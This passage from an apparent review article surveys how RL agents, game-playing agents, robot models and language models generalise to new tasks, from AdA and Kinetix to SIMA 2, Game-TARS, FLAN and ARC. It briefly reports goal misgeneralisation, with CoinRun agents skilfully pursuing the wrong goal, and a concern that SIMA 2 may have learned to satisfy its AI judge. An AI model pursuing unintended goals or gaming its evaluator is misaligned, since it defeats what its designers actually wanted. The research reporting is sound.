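Only errors in the last trial count, because a surprise in the first trial may just mean that the agent is exploring, while a surprise in the last suggests it still has something to learn about the task. Both methods did much better than drawing tasks at random, and replay did best when the agent had many trials. The chosen tasks became more complex as training went on, although neither method was designed to choose complex tasks.

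AdA's memory is a transformer that can look back about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt to the tasks, but adding attention over its stored past states made up most of the difference. Adaptation therefore probably depended on the ability to look up particular past events rather than on the transformer itself. A transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million unless it first spent four billion steps learning partly from a smaller trained agent.

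### AdA's tests and the comparison with people

The main test used 1,000 tasks that a program drew from the same distribution as the training tasks. The terrain layouts were new, and none of the combinations of goal and rules had occurred in training. Bauer and colleagues scored AdA on its last trial, relative to a copy that had trained further on the test tasks. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA did better with more trials, including when it had 8 or 13, more than it ever had in training. Its score with a single trial matched that of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse.

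The AdA team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. People would remember a task they had already played, so each person played each task with only one number of trials, and the team compared groups given different numbers of trials. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply.

This supports a claim about how fast AdA adapts within a task, but it is much weaker evidence that AdA learns like a person in general. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in this world, more than a century of continuous play, while the people had played 23 practice tasks. The people also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The tasks on which AdA and people differed are more informative. People could use one object as a tool to move another and AdA could not, and such situations are extremely rare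 in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people failed, probably because those tasks needed very precise control.

AdA never trained on the hand-written tasks, but the team used scores on them to choose the training settings for its best agent, so they were not a fully independent test. The 1,000 generated tasks come from the training distribution, so neither set measures how AdA would do in a very different world. The test is still harder than the original XLand because the agent had to discover hidden rules as well as reach a new goal, although every rule had the same form and involved the same few shapes and colours.

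### Size, memory and variety

Bauer and colleagues measured how AdA's scores depended on its network, its memory and its training tasks. Between 6 million and 265 million transformer parameters, the relation was roughly

$$1 - \text{score} \approx C N^{-a},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ and $a$ are constants. If doubling the network removes a tenth of the shortfall from a perfect score, the next doubling removes a tenth of what is left. The slope was steeper when the agent had more trials, so size helped adaptation more than it helped first attempts. It also had a particularly large effect on the tasks AdA did worst on. The fit was not exact, each size had only one training run, and training had not converged. Once the cost of computing was taken into account, the largest network was not always the best choice.

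Scores on five-trial episodes similarly kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though these episodes lasted at most 1,500 steps and already fit in the smallest memory. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the transformer can more easily use stored activations directly than rely on information passed up through its layers.

Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials and given a longer memory kept improving for more than 30 minutes of play. The agents' ability to keep learning in context therefore depended on how many trials they were trained on.

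To test the effect of task variety, they compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on a pool of 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger of two networks gained more. This is consistent with the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, in which larger transformers tended to need more varied tasks before they stopped memorising. The larger pool had both more terrains and more games, so it is unclear which of the two helped. In a separate comparison, larger networks helped less when the training tasks were simpler.

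AdA could also learn from a demonstration, which its training had never included. When an expert agent controlled the character in the first trial, AdA did better in later trials than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the expert.

### Random physics problems

XLand's code is not public, which makes its results difficult for others to check. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) released *Kinetix*, a comparable experiment in two dimensions, with code and trained models. A Kinetix level contains circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Tasks as varied as robot walking, pinball and landing a spacecraft can all be set up with this goal.

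The agent trained for five billion steps on randomly generated levels, many of which are impossible. To find useful levels, Matthews and colleagues let the agent attempt a large number and kept those with the highest value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A level it solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. In preliminary runs, prioritised level replay, which had helped AdA, worked no better than training on random levels, so a curriculum method that helps in one family of tasks may do nothing in another.

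They tested the agent on 74 levels that people had designed. It solved most of the small ones without further training and some of the medium ones. On the large ones it improved slowly and unevenly. The random generator could in principle produce any of these levels, but it will almost never assemble a working walker. A designed level with a walker is therefore effectively new to the agent, even though it lies within the training distribution.

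Matthews and colleagues also put an unreachable target at the top of the screen and measured whether the agent moved its machine underneath the target. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven craft, and slightly less well with a snake. It also had some success with randomly assembled machines, so it had learned something about moving unfamiliar bodies towards a goal.

In one level, a car must back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent reached it in about 5% of its first attempts and became reliable after a little more training on the level. A 5% success rate is poor zero-shot performance, but it gives an RL algorithm some successes to reinforce. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of the 74 levels. The general agent also had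 five billion steps of earlier practice, so the two agents did not have equal training, though one general agent can serve as the starting point for many levels. On the large levels, fine-tuning the general agent usually beat training from scratch, but on one of them the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly.

### Methods that generalise without a general agent

Some of the best-known results on generality in RL are about learning methods such as DreamerV3, which trains a new network for each task. In DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, a computer learned the update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. Researchers then tested the rule in environments that had not been used to learn it. The results are evidence that the rule generalises, but agents that use it still have to train in each new environment.

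### The right skill with the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

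In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same actions and the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience favours the intended goal. This is a case of the hidden uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe, except that the agent is uncertain about what earns reward. The coin was also at the far right in the test levels of the first CoinRun experiments, so the 98% score on new levels shows that the agents could get through unfamiliar terrain but is no evidence that they were looking for coins.

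A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that success rates can mislead in these tests. An agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved, but a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent ran straight past coins, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

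Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less likely as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two goals the training had failed to distinguish. Someone who has not noticed the ambiguity would not know what to vary, and a test that shares it, as the original one did, will not reveal the problem.

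### Varying the rules, and learning from one task to the next

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that researchers confuse three kinds of variety: more experience of the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and more environments with different rules. By rules they mean which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. They think only the third kind prepares an agent for a world that works differently.

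By this standard, Procgen and the original XLand mostly vary the tasks, while AdA's production rules change how the world responds. Kinetix is harder to classify, since its physics never changes but the same action moves a different machine in every level. All of these experiments kept the form of the observations the same between training and test. The argument seems plausible to that extent, because nobody should expect an agent to handle a kind of change it has never faced. But the argument comes from a position paper, and none of the experiments above compares adding rules with adding tasks for the same amount of training compute.

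AdA's trials all repeat a single task, but an agent might also learn from a series of different tasks that have something in common. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models. The models' earlier training is not fully known, but the researchers controlled the hidden pattern that links the tasks. In one example, a model plays ten guessing games in a row and must find a number between 1 and 1,000 each time. The number is always one of the same three, so a player who notices this can soon stop searching and guess one of them. When not told of any pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly went back to halving the full range. In a related game, Gemini wrote that all nine earlier answers had been below 2,300, but its next first guess was 5,365.

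Mittal and colleagues then used RL to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximize its total reward over sequences of ten games. They compared it with a copy trained on single games. When the games were familiar but the hidden pattern was new, the model trained on sequences earned 26% more reward on average and did better in five of six games. To find out why, they had one model play the early number-guessing games and gave its history to the other. The advantage came mostly from making better use of past games, and less from collecting more useful information in them.

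The gains were smaller in games left out of training. A model trained on three games and tested on a fourth earned 14% more than before RL, with gains of 2% to 21% in individual games. On number guessing its total was 3.6, against 3.0 before RL and 7.9 for a model that had also practised number guessing. Mittal and colleagues don't compare these results with training on single games, so part of the gain may come from playing each game better rather than from learning across games. In number guessing, the model's reward still fell by 9% from the first game to the last. This was a smaller fall than before RL, but a model that was learning the pattern should have improved.

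## Game and robot agents built on pretrained models

The agents in XLand and Kinetix began with random weights, so everything they learned about a purple cube or a motor came from the simulator. An agent that begins as a model pretrained on web text and images may have learned what a campfire looks like, and that building one takes wood, before it first plays a game. That should help in new worlds, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because the experimenters no longer know everything the agent has learned from.

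DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early general agent. It converted all its data, including text, images and actions, into sequences of tokens and learned to predict them. *Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) points out that Gato still needed a separate way of encoding actions for each domain, so it had no common set of controls that worked across domains. Gato showed that one network can hold many skills, but this does not establish that practice on one task helps with another.

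Google's RT-2 (2023) was closer to the current approach. Its developers took a model pretrained on web images and text and trained it further to output robot actions, making it a vision-language-action model. The main finding, stated in the paper's subtitle, is that such models "transfer web knowledge to robotic control". For example, a robot that has practised picking up cups and apples may be able to pick up a toy dinosaur on request, using a movement it already knows, if pretraining has taught the model what a toy dinosaur looks like. Pretraining should help much less when the task needs a new movement, because web pages contain very few motor commands.

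### How SIMA 2 learned to play

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, applies this approach to commercial 3D games. The agent plays through the same interface as a person, with no access to the game's internal state (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It sees the screen, reads an instruction such as "Find a campfire", and writes text that a program translates into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. The text can also contain reasoning and replies to the user.

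The team started from a pretrained Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast model that is generally less capable than Gemini Pro, and first trained it to imitate people. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Recordings of play contain no written reasoning, so the team used Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. They also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data, which they found crucial for preserving the model's original abilities. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where success could be checked automatically.

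All this took place in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. Tests in these ten worlds started from saved game states that were not in the training data. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and nearly as often as people who had experience with the games. The human comparison slightly favors SIMA 2, because some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds and people did better without the limits. SIMA 2 still did clearly worse than people at fighting and gathering resources.

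### Two games it had never played

These first tests used new situations in familiar worlds. For a harder test, the team excluded two games from training, Minecraft and ASKA, a game in which the player builds a Viking village. The Minecraft test used 50 combat, harvesting and crafting tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each run with 15 random seeds.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up something right next to it. In Minecraft, it managed two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26 of the 50. A task counts as managed even if the agent succeeds in only a few of its 15 attempts, so 26 of 50 is not a success rate.

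Minecraft is a weak test of novelty, even though SIMA 2 had never played it. The web is full of Minecraft guides, wikis and videos, and Gemini has presumably learned from them what coal looks like and which tool will mine it. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the Minecraft test as a way to see how far SIMA 2 can rely on Gemini's existing understanding of the game.

ASKA is a better test because an early version only went on sale in June 2024, so people have written much less about it. It still overlaps with the training games, since one of them, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game and requires many of the same skills, such as gathering materials, crafting tools and using menus. Gemini's training data may also contain text about ASKA, but outsiders cannot check this.

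The team also tested people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, giving them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. Bolton and colleagues conclude that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game. They counted only first attempts because people learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 would probably compare less well after ten minutes, because it can remember only a short stretch of its own play. AdA, by contrast, was trained to improve from one trial to the next. People failed more often because they ran out of time, while SIMA 2 failed because it explored badly.

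The team also tried SIMA 2 in more unusual settings. Following a person's instructions, it played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. SIMA 2 inferred from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down a mouse button. It also walked to requested places in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, a DeepMind model, generated in real time. The team did not measure success rates, so these examples show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it fails.

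### Practice without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 can practise in a new game without recordings of people playing it. One Gemini model sets a task based on the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the cycle.

SIMA 2 first trained on a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. Before this training, it succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it succeeded at all of them and had a higher average score than people who had played ASKA for several hours. When Gemini chose the tasks, SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. It then followed a person's instructions and got far enough in the game to build a shelter within an hour.

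By this point ASKA was a training game, so these scores measure how well SIMA 2 can learn a new game, not how well it plays one it hasn't trained on. The team also used Gemini's scores both to train SIMA 2 and to evaluate it, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini rates highly. The team had adjusted the scoring to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this concern.

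Another experiment tested whether the practice carried over to new places. SIMA 2 practised only in city scenes generated by Genie 3, with tasks like finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, with tasks like walking to a red mushroom, and it improved on most of those too. The tasks mainly tested navigation, and Gemini was again the judge.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), likens the agent's transfer of concepts between games, such as from "mining" to "harvesting", to the broad generalisation of human cognition. That comparison goes well beyond the evidence from two held-out games. The announcement also says that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that require multi-step reasoning and with precise keyboard and mouse control.

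### Training on hundreds of games

Game-TARS, from ByteDance, also plays with a keyboard and mouse but was trained on far more games, about 500 in the full training set. Wang and colleagues started from a vision-language model and trained it on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of play.

The W key moves the character forward in many games, so a model trained on many game recordings tends to press W even when the instructions name a different key. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped keys at random in the training data and described the new controls in the prompt. They also rescaled the mouse movements at random, so that the model had to infer the mouse's sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements. Both changes vary how the world responds to an action, and Zhang, Kong and colleagues think an agent needs this kind of variety.

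Game-TARS is best known for roughly doubling the previous best success rate in Minecraft. Its training data contained a large amount of Minecraft, so this result tested new tasks and maps in a familiar game. The zero-shot results come from four browser games, the shooting game ViZDoom, and MiniWorld, a simple navigation simulator.

In the browser games, Wang and colleagues compared Game-TARS's best score from at least five runs with the best score from at least four people new to the game. Game-TARS came close to the best human score in most of the games and beat it in two. However, the games paused while the model was computing, which removes much of the difficulty of a racing or jumping game. In ViZDoom, Game-TARS did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps. It had not trained on ViZDoom, but it had trained on other shooting games.

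Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected the training data for *NitroGen* without paying anyone to play. Some players post videos with a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen that lights up each button as they press it. A program located the controller in each video and read off which buttons the player pressed, with an average accuracy of 96%. This produced 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games.

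NitroGen is a much simpler agent than SIMA 2 or Game-TARS. It takes a single frame as input, outputs the next 16 actions and cannot follow instructions. It uses a pretrained image encoder but no language model, so its pretraining consists mostly of imitating play in other games. This makes it a fairly direct test of whether training on some games helps with another.

In each of two tests, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining and then fine-tuned the network on that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on that game with the same data and computing budget. Pretraining improved task completion by an average of 10% in a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game, a type that was more common in the pretraining data.

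The gains also depended on the task. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, pretraining improved success by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but by only 5% in tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so 52% would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. The paper's headline claim of "up to 52%" on unseen games comes from combat tasks in one game, after further training on that game. Skills that many games share transferred well, but the agent still had to learn a game's own mechanics mostly from that game.

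NitroGen could also complete tasks without fine-tuning, but the model tested had trained on the whole dataset, which may have included some of the same fixed levels. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time, so memorisation of levels probably doesn't explain the scores. This is evidence of generalisation to new levels rather than to new games.

### A robot and an air fryer

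Robots have less room for trial and error than game agents, and the web has no equivalent for robots of 40,000 hours of labelled gameplay. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models to control many kinds of robots, released π0.7 in April 2026. The company claims in its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), that the model does a wide range of dexterous tasks as well as specialist models fine-tuned for them, and that it shows the "first signs of compositional generalization".

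The main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team searched the training data and found only two relevant episodes. According to BusinessGhana, one showed a different robot pushing an air fryer closed. The other, from a public dataset, showed another robot putting a plastic bottle inside one. The model had also learned from web data, which may have taught it what an air fryer looks like and how people use it.

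The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model fails at this task without guidance and succeeds when a person coaches it through each step. BusinessGhana describes the uncoached attempt more favourably. The two accounts may describe the same behaviour, since a robot can do several steps sensibly and still not finish the job. With coaching, the person supplies the plan and the robot only has to carry out short instructions, each closer to something in its training. He and colleagues found a similar gap between single operations and sequences in language models.

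The company can use the coached attempts to train a second, higher-level model that gives the instructions, so the robot can then do the task without a person coaching it. Nobody has to steer the robot by remote control to collect demonstrations. The final performance is not zero-shot, because this is further training on the task.

In another test, π0.7 folded laundry with a robot that never did so in the training data. The data did include other robots folding laundry, so the model had to transfer a known skill to a new body. According to The Decoder, the company claims that the model matched experienced human operators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time. The comparison is appropriate because the operators also had experience with the task but not with the robot. As with the air fryer, these results come from the company's own tests.

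It can be very hard to establish what is new to such a model. The team found two episodes when it looked for air fryers, but the robot may have learned some of the same movements from handling a drawer or a toaster oven. "It's very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from," Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told BusinessGhana. She said it is also very hard to predict where the model will succeed or fail. In October 2026, the company began offering its newest models through an online service where customers can upload their own data and fine-tune the models. This suggests the company expects many robots and tasks to need their own training data.

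### How much comes from pretraining

Bolton and colleagues tested Gemini, without any gameplay training, in the ten worlds used to train SIMA 2. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Newer models may do better, but pretraining on language and images was not enough for these 2025 models, so SIMA 2 needed gameplay training to become competent even in the worlds it trained on.

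It is harder to tell how much Gemini contributed to SIMA 2's performance. SIMA 1 trained on most of the same games but did much worse than SIMA 2 in new ones. It had a pretrained image encoder but learned language from scratch, so it learned only the words that appeared in its gameplay data. This suggests that Gemini's knowledge of language and the world helped SIMA 2 a lot. But SIMA 2 also trained on an additional game and on examples with written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

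SIMA 2's response to other languages is clearer evidence. All of its gameplay data was in English, yet it can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. It also interprets an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. It must have got this understanding from Gemini, because the gameplay data did not contain it. It learned the movements for chopping down a tree from gameplay training.

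Wang and colleagues found that adding 200 billion tokens from other games to Game-TARS's training raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general image and video data, along with recordings of agents doing other computer tasks, raised it further to 72%. The general data helped less than the other games did, but the model had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the comparison shows only what extra general data adds. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, and Minecraft was a familiar game throughout.

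To separate the contributions of web pretraining and gameplay training, researchers would have to train identical networks on the same gameplay, with and without web pretraining, and test both in a game like ASKA. They would also need to test the pretrained model there without gameplay training. Even then, they might not be able to say what share of the success came from each. Suppose the network succeeds at 3% of tasks with only pretraining, 3% with only gameplay training, and 20% with both. Most of the success would then depend on having both, so it would make little sense to credit half of it to each.

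After gameplay training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by 15% on AIME (a mathematics competition), 20% on GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and 8% on a coding test, all in relative terms. Bolton and colleagues call these losses modest, but the 20% drop in science seems substantial for an agent that is supposed to benefit from Gemini's knowledge.

In *GameWorld* (2026), Ouyang, Hu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Oxford independently tested how well general models can play games. They gave the models 170 tasks in 34 browser games and checked success directly from the state of each game. The games include well-known ones like Pac-Man, 2048 and Minesweeper, so the models had probably read about many of them. The models often made meaningful progress, but even the best was far from human performance.

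Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the controls caused the poor results. Some models had to operate the mouse and keyboard, while others could choose named actions such as "jump", which a program then carried out. Both groups had similar weaknesses, particularly in timing, navigation and coordinating long sequences of actions. The games paused while the models generated their responses, so slow responses don't explain the poor results either. In a separate version without pauses, the models also had to respond in time.

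## Language models given tasks they were not trained for

The models in GameWorld had to follow a screen and operate controls, which pretraining on text does little to prepare them for. Language models are better suited to written tasks, which researchers have given them since GPT-2, at first in ordinary language and later with data that looks nothing like prose.

### Tasks written as text

Radford and colleagues pretrained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on about eight million web pages. To get a summary, they gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people on the web often write before a summary. To get a translation, they gave it several lines of the form "English sentence = French sentence" and then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign.

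GPT-2 did much worse on some of these tasks than on CoQA. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of questions people typed into Google. It did better on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, with an accuracy of 53% compared with 19% for the best previous language model.

GPT-2's translation result is the most informative about tasks outside training, because Radford and colleagues had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from French to English, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. This is poor translation, but GPT-2 had seen very little French, and some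 of that was in English pages that quoted a French phrase and explained it.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, took the same approach with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and usually put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 F1 without other worked examples and 85.0 with them, compared with 55 for GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, examples raised its accuracy from 64% to 71%. But when it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it got 49%, about the same as random guessing.

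Some of these scores could come from test questions in the training data. Brown and colleagues tried to filter such questions out, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Arithmetic was a clearer test. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, and a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems, so it must have worked out most of its correct answers somehow, although it had certainly seen other sums. Its accuracy on five-digit additions was about 9%, so it had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

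Language models may learn less from the examples in a prompt than they seem to. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples still helped by showing the format, the kind of input and the range of possible answers. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which examples mostly help a model infer which familiar task it has been given.

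*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) compared language models' scores on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected. The models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have been in their training data, they rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Newer datasets may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason to distrust few-shot scores on well-known benchmarks from this period.

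### Holding out whole types of task

Two groups reduced the problem in 2021 by controlling the fine-tuning data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task and wrote instructions for each dataset. They fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on all types but one, named the result FLAN, and tested it on the type left out. For example, to test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that kind from fine-tuning.

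FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in the prompt. More importantly, it usually beat the model it started from, so the gain came from fine-tuning on other types of task. The gain depended on the instructions, since fine-tuning with them gave an average of about 55% on held-out types of task, compared with 37% when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without them. Fine-tuning also helped much less on tasks that already looked like continuing a text, such as choosing the end of a story. So FLAN probably learned mainly to recognise the task an instruction describes, which let it use skills from pretraining. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training lowered scores on held-out types.

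Sanh, Webson and colleagues used a similar design in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, with many differently worded prompts that volunteers wrote. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3, which was 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

T0 may not have been following its instructions very closely. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick tested T0 and other models on sentence inference with irrelevant or deliberately misleading prompts, and the models often did well anyway. A person given the wrong instruction would do the wrong task, so a model that still gives the intended answer is probably reacting to how the inputs look.

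FLAN and T0 are good evidence that training on some types of language task helps with others. But every held-out type was an established research task, so the web pages used in pretraining could well have contained examples of it. The inputs were also all in ordinary English.

### Images, sound and numbers

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress images and sound. They turned each pixel or sound sample into a character and used the model's predictions to compress sequences of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

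These figures leave out the size of the model. Recovering one gigabyte of data from the compressed files requires Chinchilla's weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes. This makes the method useless for storing images, but it is still a fair test of how well the model predicts.

This is probably because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, sounds tend to repeat, and a model trained on enough text has learned to pick up such regularities within a sequence. Pretraining on text is not always enough. When Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers on Wikipedia alone, the compressed images and sound were larger than the raw data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*. Their models, with only millions of parameters, compressed text, images and sound well after training on all three, but generally transferred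 poorly to a kind of data they had not trained on.

*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3-era models on abstract grid puzzles from ARC, a benchmark described below, with each coloured cell written as a number. The best model solved 85 of 800 puzzles. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random tokens from the vocabulary, so that a blue cell might become an unrelated word, the model still solved about 44. It could therefore follow some patterns whatever the symbols, but about half of its successes depended on familiar ones.

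In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote time series, such as daily electricity use, as strings of digits and had GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 continue them. The forecasts were about as good as those of specialist forecasting models trained on the series, and sometimes better. Some of the series were published after the language models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens.

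A later study by Tan, Merrill and colleagues, *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), took three popular forecasting systems built around a pretrained language model and removed the language model or replaced it with a simple layer. In most cases the forecasts stayed as good or improved. All three systems were trained on the series they had to forecast, and with that much direct training, pretraining on text may have nothing left to add. Gruver and colleagues gave their models no such training, so the later result does not refute theirs, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation. It does show that a good forecast from a system containing a language model is not evidence of transfer from text.

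### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data or build it in by hand. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A chess player who reaches a certain level after 100 games has learned more efficiently than one who needed 10,000, even if a match between them would end in a draw. In outline, a system gets credit on each task in proportion to

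$$\text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}},$$

where generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the test situations differ from those the system practised. The formal version uses the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Chollet therefore also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

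Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of input and output grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and one more input grid whose output is missing. In a typical puzzle, coloured cells are scattered over a black input grid, and in the output they have all dropped to the bottom of their columns. A single example might fit both "move every cell down three rows" and "let every cell fall", but a second example in which the cells start higher up rules out the first. The solver has to apply the right rule to the last grid and get every cell correct.

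Every ARC puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The rules use only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist and can move. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest built around the puzzles. The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, an entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights on the test puzzle's own examples before the network answers.

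Language models that answer immediately did badly on these puzzles, and still did in early 2026 despite being much larger. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, made progress. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

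ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules, and its designers tried to leave out any that a program could solve by brute-force search (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier version. For each puzzle, at least two untrained members of the public found the solution.

### Games without instructions

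ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The main source on its design is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the contests and test commercial models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player is told only that it is a game, not what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels that build on one another, and contains no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, such as a door key. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

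ARC-AGI-3 puts language models in a situation similar to that of AdA, which had to discover hidden rules in a 3D world. But AdA had practised for 100 billion steps in that world and was given its goal at the start, while ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test models in environments they have not seen before.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores about

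$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

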